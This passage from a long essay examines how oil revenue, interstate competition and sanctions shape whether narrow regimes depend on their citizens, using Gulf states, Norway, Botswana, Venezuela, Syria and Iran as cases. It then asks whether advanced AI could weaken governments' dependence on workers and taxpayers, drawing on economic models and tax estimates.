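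Kuwait is more generous partly because it has several times as much oil per citizen. A ruler who collects $60 billion a year and has 1.5 million citizens can give each of them $10,000 and keep three-quarters of the money. With 30 million citizens, he could give each only $2,000, even if he kept nothing.

But a ruler who can afford to share still needs a reason to do it, and Gulf rulers have several. They recruit officials and soldiers from their citizens, and members of a large ruling family may look for support outside the family against one another. They also worry about revolt. In January 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, Kuwait's emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and more than a year of free basic food, officially to mark two national anniversaries. Saudi Arabia's king soon promised about $130 billion in extra spending. Bahrain,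 which has much less oil, crushed its protests with the help of Saudi troops.

These benefits have lasted for decades, but rulers can withdraw them. Since 2024 Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. Those who lost it also risked losing the benefits that came with it. The state can decide who is entitled to money and how much, so this kind of sharing falls short of inclusion.

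Foreign workers have little claim on the oil money. They make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and about two-thirds of Kuwait's, and they do most of the private-sector work. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a worker's right to live in the country depends on an employer. For many years, a worker in Qatar also needed that employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. Qatar removed most of these restrictions between 2018 and 2020, under international pressure before the 2022 football World Cup, and then introduced a minimum wage of about $275 a month. Foreign workers still have no political rights and almost no route to citizenship.

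Most migrant workers in the Gulf came because they could earn more than at home, so their position differs from that of Russian serfs. But the Gulf states depend heavily on their labour and have given them hardly any power. An employer can replace a worker who complains with another from a very large pool abroad, and the government can deport anyone who organises a strike. Gulf rulers need large numbers of workers but no particular group of them. The bargaining power that black miners and factory workers gained in South Africa depended on employers being unable to replace them so easily.

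Kuwait and Qatar therefore share their oil income fairly widely among citizens, but citizens are a minority that most residents can never join.

### Norway and Botswana

Norway was already a stable democracy when oil companies found a large field in its part of the North Sea in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and invests the state's oil income in a fund, from which governments aim to spend only the expected yearly return. Norwegians also pay high taxes on their own incomes, so the state has continued to depend on them for revenue. The government could have cut those taxes and relied on oil, but it had to answer to voters who already expected good public services.

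Botswana became independent in 1966 as one of the poorest countries in the world, and prospectors found its first big diamond deposit the following year. It already had competitive elections, and its Tswana chiefs had long discussed public business in open meetings where men could criticise them. Seretse Khama, the first president and the heir to the largest chieftaincy, put mineral rights, including those of his own people, under the central government. The state became an equal partner in the main mining company and spent much of its income on roads, schools and clinics. For several decades Botswana was one of the fastest-growing economies in the world, although it remains very unequal. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the government also removed many of the San people from a game reserve where they had long lived.

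Both cases suggest that a country with accountable institutions before the money arrives is more likely to keep them. But people usually choose these two because they turned out well, which is the mistake Geddes warned against. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could give similar places different amounts of oil money. Brazil comes close, because its rules distribute offshore oil royalties among towns almost at random. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, found that the money helps sitting politicians win re-election where local institutions are weak. They theorize that politicians there divert the money into favours for voters. This is good evidence about elections in Brazil, but mayors there work within a national democracy they can't abolish.

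A mathematical model from Princeton, described in *The "Resource Curse"* (Clase, 2026), shows how early differences could become permanent. In the model, mining or drilling weakens public institutions, so less of the money reaches schools and infrastructure. Other industries then fail to develop, and the country becomes even more dependent on the resource. Places that start with better education and stronger social ties can avoid this trap, but a temporary shock can push even a diversified economy into it. Because the model combines relationships that other researchers had already found, it shows that starting conditions could decide the outcome but does not test whether they usually did.

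Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that oil has not caused Guyana's recent democratic decline. They blame ethnic divisions and election rules that give the winner almost everything. A resource curse should be easy to find in Guyana, because its institutions are weak and the oil money is enormous for so small a country. But it began pumping oil only in late 2019, and six or seven years is a short time. Growing oil income also gives rivals more reason to fight for control of the government.

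### When the rent runs out

If oil money keeps a regime in power, losing it should endanger the regime. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil output per head had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic than before. Many countries were becoming more democratic in those years anyway, so Andersen and colleagues compared each one with the general trend among the 36. After fifteen years, the countries past their peak had gained about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and those that peaked after 1980 had gained about 13.

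The order of events fits the theory well. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was lower by about 10 per cent of national income a decade later. Pro-democracy protests and electoral competition both increased over the first six or seven years. Repression hardly changed in that time, but it declined after about ten years. These countries still ended up much less democratic than countries without oil, so the loss of oil income seems to have loosened autocratic rule more often than it brought democracy.

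A sudden fall in the oil price is a harsher test, but the Saudi monarchy survived one with its power almost intact. The price roughly halved in the first months of 1986, after several years of decline. Saudi Arabia's oil revenue fell from more than $100 billion in 1981 to less than $20 billion in 1986. The government spent the reserves of well over $100 billion that it had saved during the boom, and later borrowed from its own banks. It cut construction projects first, so foreign companies and workers bore much of the loss. In January 1988 it announced an income tax on foreigners, many of whom threatened to leave, and it dropped the plan within days. Citizens kept their jobs and paid no income tax. After the Gulf War of 1991, the king faced petitions for reform and created a consultative council, whose members he appointed himself.

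Algeria earned almost all its export income from oil and gas, and had a large population to support and large foreign debts. Its export earnings fell by around 40 per cent in 1986, and the government cut imports and subsidies. In October 1988 young people rioted in Algiers and other cities, and the army killed hundreds of them. President Chadli Bendjedid then ended the ruling party's monopoly and allowed free elections. When an Islamist party came close to winning a parliamentary majority in the first round in December 1991, the generals forced Bendjedid out and cancelled the second round. Wright and colleagues record the result as one autocracy replacing another. The civil war that followed killed perhaps 100,000 people or more.

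The same fall in oil prices hurt both Algeria and Saudi Arabia, but the Saudi rulers had savings and fewer citizens to satisfy. They also made no large political concessions, while Bendjedid opened up Algeria's political system at a very bad time. Gorbachev did much the same in the Soviet Union, which also lost a good part of its foreign earnings in 1986. The Algerian and Saudi cases alone can't show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that a regime with enough savings can survive a slump of ten years or more.

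Elections gave Botswana a much easier way to respond when its own rent fell. Demand for its diamonds slumped in 2023 and 2024, and in October 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence. The president conceded within days.

### Venezuela

Venezuela had been a major oil exporter for decades when it became a democracy in 1958, and the parties that shared power afterwards used oil revenue to satisfy both business and labour. In the 1980s and 1990s, falling oil income brought austerity and deadly riots, and many voters lost faith in the parties. In December 1998, when oil cost only about $10 a barrel, they elected Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup.

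An oil state still depends on some of its workers, as Chávez found in December 2002, when managers and employees of the national oil company joined a general strike that cut production to a fraction of its usual level. He outlasted the strike, dismissed about 18,000 of them and filled many of their posts with supporters. This gave him control of the company and its money, but the company lost much of its expertise. Rising oil prices hid the damage for the next ten years and paid for large social programmes.

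The price of oil fell from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016. By then Nicolás Maduro had succeeded Chávez, and Venezuela's government had few savings and heavy debts. Between 2013 and 2021 the economy shrank by about three-quarters, one of the worst peacetime collapses any country has suffered. Nearly eight million people, about a quarter of the population, left. American sanctions made the later years worse, but oil output had already fallen by about half before the United States imposed its main oil sanctions in 2019.

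None of this brought the government down. Maduro gave army officers control of food imports, mines and the oil company itself, so the people best able to remove him had a financial interest in keeping him in power. Gold and smuggling replaced some of the lost oil income. His security forces broke up large protests in 2014, 2017 and 2019, and many of the people most likely to join new ones had emigrated. In July 2024 the electoral authority declared that he had won another term, but it did not publish detailed results. The opposition published tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines, which gave its candidate about two-thirds of the vote.

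American forces captured Maduro in a raid on Caracas in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In late October she promised elections "with the world as witness", under a plan backed by Washington, but gave no exact date, according to CNN Chile's *Elecciones en Venezuela* (2026). Cooperativa's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela con una autoridad "renovada"* (2026) reports that she also told the security forces not to detain anyone without a court order, as complaints of arbitrary arrests continued.

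When *The New Yorker* asked Rodríguez whether she would run for president, she replied "I don't know" (Mann, 2026, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*). She has since called Maduro's capture the start of a transformation, but the presidential election still had no date in early December (Lopez, 2026, *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start*). Maduro is gone, but an official from his government still runs Venezuela, and voters have not yet had a chance to replace her.

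## Whether rival states eliminate narrow regimes

Maduro stayed in power through economic collapse, mass emigration and a lost election, until American troops removed him in a single raid. More generally, competition between states might eliminate narrow regimes that their own subjects cannot remove. On this argument, a government that gives more people rights and opportunities can raise more money, recruit more willing soldiers, develop better technology and attract migrants. Its narrower rivals must copy it or fall behind and risk conquest. Broader states would then spread over time even if no narrow regime ever destroyed itself.

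### What the argument requires

Britain after 1688 shows how broader government could make a state stronger, even when it included only the rich. Parliament now controlled taxation, and many of the people who lent to the government sat there or had friends who did, so lenders trusted the government to repay them. It paid up to 14 per cent interest in the early 1690s but only about 3 per cent by the late 1730s. A million pounds a year in tax covers the interest on about £7 million of debt at 14 per cent, and on about £33 million at 3 per cent. Cheap loans helped Britain to fight France repeatedly, even though France had far more people.

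Competition can eliminate narrow regimes only if several independent states threaten one another enough to make weakness dangerous, and if the stronger states owe their strength to inclusion. Some states have been able to tax heavily without inclusion, as Song China did without any assembly. A larger population can also outweigh a greater ability to tax. If average incomes are equal, a broad state of 10 million people that can spend 15 per cent of their income on war has less to spend than a narrow empire of 50 million that can spend 5 per cent.

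The evidence on technology and migration is mixed. Von Knebel cites a study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies less innovative, but also two that found no such link. About 2.7 million people, or one in seven, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961. Its government then built the Berlin Wall and stayed in power for another 28 years.

### How often foreign force ends regimes

Defeat in war and other foreign interventions together seem to have ended very roughly a fifth of the regimes in Djuve and colleagues' data, which begin in 1789. They rank as the fourth and fifth most common causes of a regime's end. The estimate of a fifth rests on a comparison with the regimes that still existed in 2016, which were about 9 per cent of the total. Defeat in war ended more regimes than that, and other interventions ended fewer.

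War ended regimes most often during the wars that followed the French Revolution and around 1945. A single conqueror or alliance brought down many regimes in those years, so their falls are not independent tests of whether narrow regimes are weak.

Djuve and colleagues also estimated which regimes were most likely to end through war. For a regime with a democracy score of *D*, the estimate adds

−4.7*D* + 3.5*D*²

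to the log-odds. A regime that scores 0.9 therefore has about a quarter of the odds of a complete autocracy. This supports the argument, though the estimate is imprecise and rests on far fewer cases than the figures for all breakdowns. Income made no clear difference. If rivals regularly eliminated regimes that kept their countries poor, poorer regimes should have fallen to them more often.

### Do democracies win more wars?

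Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, counted the wars since 1815 again, using the methods of scholars who believe that democracy helps states win. Excluding draws, democracies had won 23 of 28 wars. In the wider set of wars where one side was more democratic, that side had won 36 of 51, or 71 per cent. If each war were a fair coin toss, the more democratic side would do this well less than 1 per cent of the time.

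But Desch doubts that democracy was the reason. Counting the Second World War as one democratic victory leaves out Germany's defeat of France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1940, even though Germany had slightly fewer people, fewer soldiers and less steel than they did. The Soviet Union then did most of the fighting against Germany on land. In other wars, the winning democracy was much stronger than its opponent. Desch cites a study which found that the stronger side won nearly 71 per cent of wars between states from 1800 to 1998, almost exactly the same share as the more democratic side won.

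Desch would set aside wars in which one side had more than twice the other's strength on two of three measures, such as steel production, troops and population, unless the stronger side's political system explains the difference. That exception matters because, if inclusion makes a country richer and more populous, leaving out lopsided wars removes some of the best evidence for the argument. In a later exchange in International Security, Dan Reiter and Allan Stam criticised Desch for cutting so many cases, and Ajin Choi presented evidence that alliances of democracies are more effective.

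Democratic leaders may also win more often because they choose easier wars. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat has good reason to attack only weak opponents. Democracies would then win more often without being any better at fighting, and they would leave powerful narrow regimes alone.

Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, questions both the record and this explanation. The advantage of democracies is no longer statistically significant once he counts draws. He also found that Lyndon Johnson's officials knew that escalating the Vietnam War would probably lead to a long and costly stalemate. Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he feared withdrawal would destroy his domestic programme.

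Democracies have won a disproportionate share of the wars that produced a winner. It is still unclear how much of this comes from broader government and how much from wealth and allies that these states would have had anyway.

### Prussia and Japan copied their rivals

Prussia's main forces lost to Napoleon at Jena and Auerstedt on a single day in October 1806. France had about three times as many people, but the speed of Prussia's collapse also exposed an internal weakness. Several fortresses surrendered almost without a fight, most of the king's subjects took no part in the fighting, and Napoleon was in Berlin within two weeks. Prussia lost about half of its territory in the peace of 1807.

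Reforming officials in Prussia concluded that people with no rights had little reason to defend the state. In October 1807 the government announced that hereditary serfdom would end by 1810 and allowed commoners to buy noble land. It then opened the officer corps to commoners and gave towns elected councils. By 1813 Prussia was fighting Napoleon again, and this time its side won. Desch attributes part of Prussia's recovery to nationalism, which strengthened the autocratic state as it had strengthened revolutionary France.

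The landowning elite kept a great deal. Many peasants had to give up a third or half of their land to own the rest outright. The king promised a constitution in 1815, but Prussia did not get one until the revolution of 1848. Napoleon was an autocrat too, so Prussia's rulers had no reason to think they needed elections to match him. They copied the wide recruitment and promotion by merit that had made his army strong.

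Japan's rulers also changed under foreign pressure, though they had not lost a major war. The Tokugawa government had faced only limited unrest until the mid-1800s, according to *Regime Transitions Revisited*. But it could not tax the whole country or command a national army, because more than 250 lords ran their own domains. This old weakness became dangerous when American warships arrived in 1853.

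The samurai who took power in Japan in 1868 abolished the domains in 1871 and began to set up a national school system the following year. In 1873 they introduced conscription, which ended their own class's monopoly on military service. They later stopped the samurai's stipends, and in 1877 the new conscript army defeated a samurai rebellion. Japan beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Yet only about 1 per cent of the population could vote in its first national election, in 1890, and most adult men did not get the vote until 1925.

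Foreign pressure gave many people in both countries more freedom and opportunities, but they gained political power much later. Such pressure doesn't always produce even that much reform. China's Qing dynasty lost wars to Britain, France and Japan without reforming as thoroughly, and still lasted seventy years after the first defeat.

### The Confederacy and the Congo Free State

The American Confederacy had about 9 million people, of whom 3.5 million were enslaved. The Union states had about 22 million people, which was about 2.4 times the Confederacy's total population but about four times its free population. They also had most of the country's factories.

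Slavery explains some of this imbalance. Most immigrants had settled in the free states. About 180,000 black soldiers served in the Union army, and most of them had been slaves. The Confederate Congress did not agree to enlist black soldiers until March 1865, less than a month before the main Confederate army surrendered. But slavery also helped the Confederacy fight, since enslaved people grew food and dug fortifications while an unusually large share of white men served in the army.

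The slave economy was still profitable when the Union overpowered the Confederacy. But slavery undermined the regime by leaving it less able to win the war than it would have been with the willing support of everyone who lived there.

Leopold's Congo Free State ended without a war. Edmund Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory but carried back mainly weapons and ammunition. He concluded that Leopold's agents were taking the rubber by force. In 1904 the British consul Roger Casement reported killings and mutilations, and Morel helped found a campaign that spread to the United States. A commission that Leopold had appointed confirmed many of the charges. Belgium took over the colony and its debts in November 1908 and agreed to pay Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude.

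Rubber had made Leopold rich, and local revolts had not come close to driving out his forces. But his hold on the Congo depended on other governments, which had recognised his claim in the 1880s partly because he had promised free trade and better treatment for its people. He also needed Belgian officers and loans. Foreigners could therefore put pressure on him in ways that the Congolese could not. The worst of the rubber terror ended, but Belgium continued to use forced labour and ruled the Congo until 1960 without giving its people any say in the central government.

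### Narrow conquerors and foreign patrons

Narrow states have also defeated broader ones. Desch cites Sparta, which defeated democratic Athens in 404 BC with the help of Persian money. In eighteenth-century Poland-Lithuania, nobles elected the king and sent deputies to a parliament. They made up perhaps 7 per cent of the population, a larger share than could vote in England at the time. But a single deputy could block parliament's decisions, and the state couldn't pay for a large army. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, and Russia invaded the next year. By 1795 the autocratic rulers of Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

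Most people in Poland-Lithuania were serfs, so its regime was broad only compared with those of its neighbours. Its fate still shows that giving more people a say can weaken a state if they use it to block taxes and decisions.

Foreign patrons can also rescue a regime that its own people or a rival would otherwise remove. Soviet troops crushed uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. When it became clear in 1989 that Gorbachev would not send them again, Communist governments fell across eastern Europe within months. Iraq conquered Kuwait in two days in August 1990, but a US-led coalition restored its monarchy the following year.

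Depending on a foreign patron also puts a regime at risk. Inkstick's *civil workshopping part ii* reports research by Theodore McLauchlin on rulers who protect themselves well against coups. If foreign support ends, their armies can still fall apart because some soldiers may start a rebellion.

### Syria and Iran

Syria shows how much a regime can depend on foreign patrons. After the uprising of 2011 turned into a civil war, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah sent fighters to help President Bashar al-Assad. Russia began bombing his opponents in 2015, when he was losing ground, and he then recovered most of the main cities. By late 2024 Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Rebels launched an offensive on 27 November and reached Damascus on 8 December, as Assad fled to Moscow.

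The rebels did not have a larger or better-equipped army. Assad's soldiers were poorly paid, and many went home without fighting. The loss of effective foreign help therefore exposed a regime that had been weak for years and that his patrons had probably kept in power for most of a decade. The government that replaced him is not yet clearly broader. Local electoral colleges, not ordinary voters, chose most members of a new parliament in October 2025, and the new president had the right to appoint the other third.

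Iran's regime has survived a much more direct attack. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. Protests in January had been the most serious challenge to the regime in years, and President Donald Trump said the war would create the conditions for Iranians to rise up. But Al-Monitor's *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026) reported in June that months of fighting had failed to remove the clerical leadership.

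Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him within about a week. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that nobody outside the leadership knew where Mojtaba was in July, and that he had not sent even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. His absence does not seem to have weakened the regime's control. Fortune's *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (2026) reports that hardliners were consolidating their power at the end of August, despite serious differences over the country's future. President Masoud Pezeshkian was still calling for negotiations.

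The regime was still in power in early September 2026, and the war seems to have made it narrower. *Iran's next opposition will come from inside its shrinking regime* (Al Nuaimi, 2026) argues that the Revolutionary Guards, the military force closest to the regime, are redefining who belongs to its inner circle, and predicts that the people they push out will form the next opposition. The rulers also face an impoverished and angry population, although *With war likely over, Iranian rulers must face demands* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that hardliners were confident they could stop any dissent by force. Six months is too short to tell whether the war has shortened the regime's life. So far, the regime has survived foreign bombing that killed a leader, while Assad fell when his foreign backers failed to help him.

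Foreign force can have disastrous effects even when it brings down a regime. Peic and Reiter, in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, found that such a change seldom led to civil war unless it came through a war between states and replaced the country's institutions as well as its leader. Both conditions held in Germany and Japan after the Allied victory in 1945, yet neither country had a civil war. The type of ruler may matter too. Geddes (2014) found that invasions, insurgencies and uprisings remove military strongmen more often than they remove military regimes or civilian dictators, and that democracy rarely follows a strongman.

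### Sanctions

Governments often use sanctions to weaken a regime without going to war. In the best-known survey, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and their colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 per cent of about 200 cases since the First World War, and in 31 per cent of the cases where the aim was to change a regime or bring democracy. Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five, mostly because he thought force or other causes explained the rest.

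The effect of sanctions seems to depend on how a ruler stays in power. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to fall but did little to threaten party or military regimes. Personalist rulers often pay their supporters with money from abroad, while party and military regimes can usually find other revenue or shift spending towards the people whose support they need.

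Sanctions can also make people more dependent on their government. Iraq's government responded to the sanctions of 1990 by giving food rations to nearly every household, and Saddam Hussein remained in power until the invasion of 2003. In South Africa, by contrast, sanctions added to pressure from workers and businesses inside the country. Success rates may understate the power of sanctions, because lists of imposed sanctions leave out governments that gave in to a threat. But the rates give little reason to expect that sanctions alone will end most narrow regimes.

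### When there are fewer rivals

All these kinds of outside pressure depend on other states being independent and willing to use their strength. Suppose each independent rival has a 5 per cent chance in any decade of becoming broad and strong enough to threaten a particular narrow regime. With *n* rivals, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

That is 64 per cent with twenty rivals, 23 per cent with five and 5 per cent with one. Real states form alliances and learn from one another, so their chances are not independent. Even so, a narrow regime generally faces less pressure when fewer states could develop differently, and it would face none of this pressure if it had no rivals.

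Conquest can reduce the number of rivals. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The number of states has grown since 1945, but the conquest of a whole country has become rare, so a weak and badly governed state such as Equatorial Guinea has little to fear from its neighbours. Nuclear weapons also allow North Korea to deter much richer enemies.

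Isolation protected the Tokugawa shoguns in much the same way. After they restricted most foreign contact in the 1630s, their army could fall far behind Europe's armies without endangering their rule until the American warships arrived.

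## What happens if AI replaces workers and taxpayers

Even rulers without serious rivals, such as the Tokugawa shoguns, needed peasants to grow rice and pay taxes. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most economic, administrative and military work more cheaply than people, could end that need. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies would then have as little reason to invest in ordinary people as the rulers of some oil states do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if AI improves slowly and no AI tries to seize power.

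### Two versions of the argument

The economic part of both works comes down to four steps:

1. AI does most valuable work better or more cheaply than people.
2. The income from that work goes to whoever owns the AI and the computers it runs on, and workers get little of it.
3. States live mainly on taxes on that income.
4. States and firms then gain little by investing in people, and people can no longer put pressure on them by refusing to work.

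Both works make the claims about work, income and taxes, and predict less investment in people. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes more directly, and expect unions to lose leverage once employers can replace workers with AI. Drago and Laine make a similar point about Silicon Valley companies, which have offered engineers free meals and laundry because the engineers were hard to replace.

The two works differ most over who would end up in control. Drago and Laine worry mainly about powerful people, such as the owners of AI companies and the governments that tax them. Kulveit and colleagues think these people could also lose control, because competition would push them to hand more decisions to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but control a shrinking share of the world's resources. In absolute disempowerment,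 they struggle to afford food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### How labour could lose its bargaining power

The economist Pascual Restrepo models the first two steps. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work and that computing power keeps growing. People may keep some jobs that the economy can grow without, such as performing or fine dining. But computers take over or share all the work that growth depends on, so one more worker is worth only the computing power needed to replace him. In a simplified version with one kind of worker, output becomes

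*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cL*),

where *Q* is the amount of computing power, *L* the number of workers, *c* the computing power needed to replace one worker, and *A* the output from each unit of computing power. Each worker earns *Ac*, and labour's share of all income is *cL*/(*Q* + *cL*).

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and replacing each would take 10 units of computing power, so together they are worth 1,000 units. If the economy has another 1,000 units in its data centres, workers earn half of all income. If the data centres have 99,000 units, workers earn 1 per cent, although each worker's wage is the same.

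Restrepo also finds that total wages would end up no lower than they were before AI, because if people could earn more without AI, some of them could set up a separate economy that doesn't use it. This argument fails if the AI economy uses up something workers also need, such as land, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. Even without such shortages, workers in some occupations could suffer large and sudden pay cuts.

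People could stay well paid and still lose the political power that striking workers had under apartheid. In the example, a general strike would cut output by half in the first case and by 1 per cent in the second. Restrepo writes that if half the population stopped working, "no one would notice".

Restrepo's model describes where such an economy would end up, but not when. He cites estimates of about 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and at least 10^16 for a human brain. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain, replacing eight billion people would take about 80,000 times the computing power the world has now. Labour's share would then fall to 1 per cent only after computing power had grown about eight-million-fold, which would take 23 years if it doubled every year. But many jobs may need much less computing power than a brain has, in which case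 labour's share would fall sooner.

Labour's share of income may also never fall that far. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) shows that if AI remains a tool that needs a person to use it, workers keep a stable share of income however cheap AI becomes. Their share collapses only if AI can do all essential tasks alone. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (Long, 2026) argues that the worry about the tax base is overstated. American history gives this view some support, since labour's share there has stayed around 60 per cent for more than a century (Kulveit and colleagues). But earlier machines always left some essential tasks that only people could do, so that record is a poor guide to what would happen if AI could do them all.

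### What has happened to jobs so far

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises the August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by three Stanford economists of payroll records for millions of American workers. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in less exposed occupations it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

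Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, which makes AI a plausible cause. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their results are descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller gap. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economic research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

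So far, AI may have made it harder to start some careers, but it hasn't noticeably reduced the economy's need for workers. These figures are weak evidence about whether it will. Growiec and colleagues point out that firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology, so the effect on employment can stay small long after the technology is capable of much more.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

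Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose a state takes 35 per cent of wages and 20 per cent of all other income, and total income is 100.

| Labour's share of income | Tax from wages | Tax from other income | Total revenue | Part of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21 | 8 | 29 | 72% |
| 30% | 10.5 | 14 | 24.5 | 43% |
| 10% | 3.5 | 18 | 21.5 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.4 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 2% |

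Revenue falls as a share of income, but the state may still get richer. If the economy has tripled in size by the time labour's share reaches 10 per cent, the state collects 64.5, more than twice as much as at the start, and only a sixth of it comes from wages. If the question is whether governments will still depend on their citizens, plentiful revenue from other sources is a greater concern than the shortage of money that economists who study AI and taxes mostly worry about.

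*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a more modest wave of automation would affect budgets in the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services. If public services grow as fast as people want them to, output rises by 12 per cent, but the budget deficit increases by almost 1 per cent of output because more income goes to lightly taxed capital. If the government instead keeps services at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.5 per cent of output. A government therefore saves a good deal of money by not using the growth to improve services, although voters may not allow this.

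A country whose AI belongs to foreigners would be more like an oil importer than an oil state, and its outlook is worse. Bastani and colleagues find that its deficit rises even when the government holds services fixed, because much of the new income goes abroad, where the country doesn't tax it.

Raising taxes on wages would not help for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could ever collect from them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give the result as a share of output,

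(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much less people work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46 per cent of output when capital earns 40 per cent of income, but only 9.5 per cent when capital earns 90 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend moving towards taxes on consumption while people still do most of the spending. If AI systems later produce most output and use most of it for their own purposes, governments would have to tax the capital those systems control. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 per cent.

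A tax on spending would raise money, but it wouldn't necessarily make the state depend on its people again. If people live on a state payment of 100 a month and the state takes back 20 when they spend it, they still cost the state 80. A ruler who wanted more money could pay them less.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the revenue of the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They expect the intelligence curse to take hold when ordinary countries start to look more like these two. This measure is useful, but Norway shows that a government can get much of its revenue from oil and still answer to voters.

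### Where the comparison with oil holds

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how any industry could come to resemble oil or mining if its owners can produce wealth by renting AI workers and no longer need people. But unlike oil in the ground, AI needs constant investment and has competing suppliers, and citizens can use it themselves.

Rulers who need investment have a reason to behave better, though mainly towards investors. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a ruler who seizes a data centre is soon left with outdated equipment. Like Olson's settled bandit, he gains more by letting the owners keep enough profit to continue investing. The owners may even win a share of power, as Kuwait's pearl merchants briefly did in 1938, but the need for investment gives the ruler no reason to include people who own no data centres.

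Competition between AI suppliers would lower the price of AI and pass some of the benefit on to customers, but it wouldn't make workers any harder to replace. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to almost nothing even with perfect competition. Having several suppliers is still valuable because it prevents one company from dictating terms to the whole economy.

Citizens' own use of AI could matter more. Someone with a capable AI system could start a business or get expert advice that only rich people could afford before, whereas a person can't do much with a barrel of crude oil. Drago and Laine hope this will keep many people economically useful for some years. The advantage may fade because everyone else has the same tools. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay arguing that, once AI does all the work and everyone has equally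 good investment advice, every fortune will grow at the same rate. People who start with nothing to invest would then have no way to catch up. Drago and Laine add that talented outsiders drove much past change, and that AI would eventually outperform even them.

AI could weaken the link between states and people more than oil has, for two reasons. Declining oil production has tended to loosen autocratic rule, but AI will not run out in the same way. Oil states also still need people to run the rest of the economy, even if many of those workers are foreigners they can deport.

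A state gains this kind of independence only if it captures the revenue. Oil had little visible effect on democracy until the 1970s, when governments took over profits that had gone to foreign companies. AI companies are mostly private, and Irwin and colleagues warn that multinational companies can shift their profits to low-tax countries. A government that failed to tax them would be poorer and would still need its citizens' taxes. A government that took over the AI industry would be closer to the oil states of the 1980s.

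Companies' need for customers may not protect the public's income, although many people assume it will. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American output, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so the economy as a whole does depend on it. But a firm that replaces its staff with AI saves all of their wages, while the loss of their spending falls almost entirely on other firms. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Falk and Tsoukalas that proposes a tax on automation for this reason. Drago and Laine think the economy could eventually manage without ordinary consumers, because governments and rich owners would buy things for their own purposes, such as building armies or settling Mars.

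### When sharing is cheap

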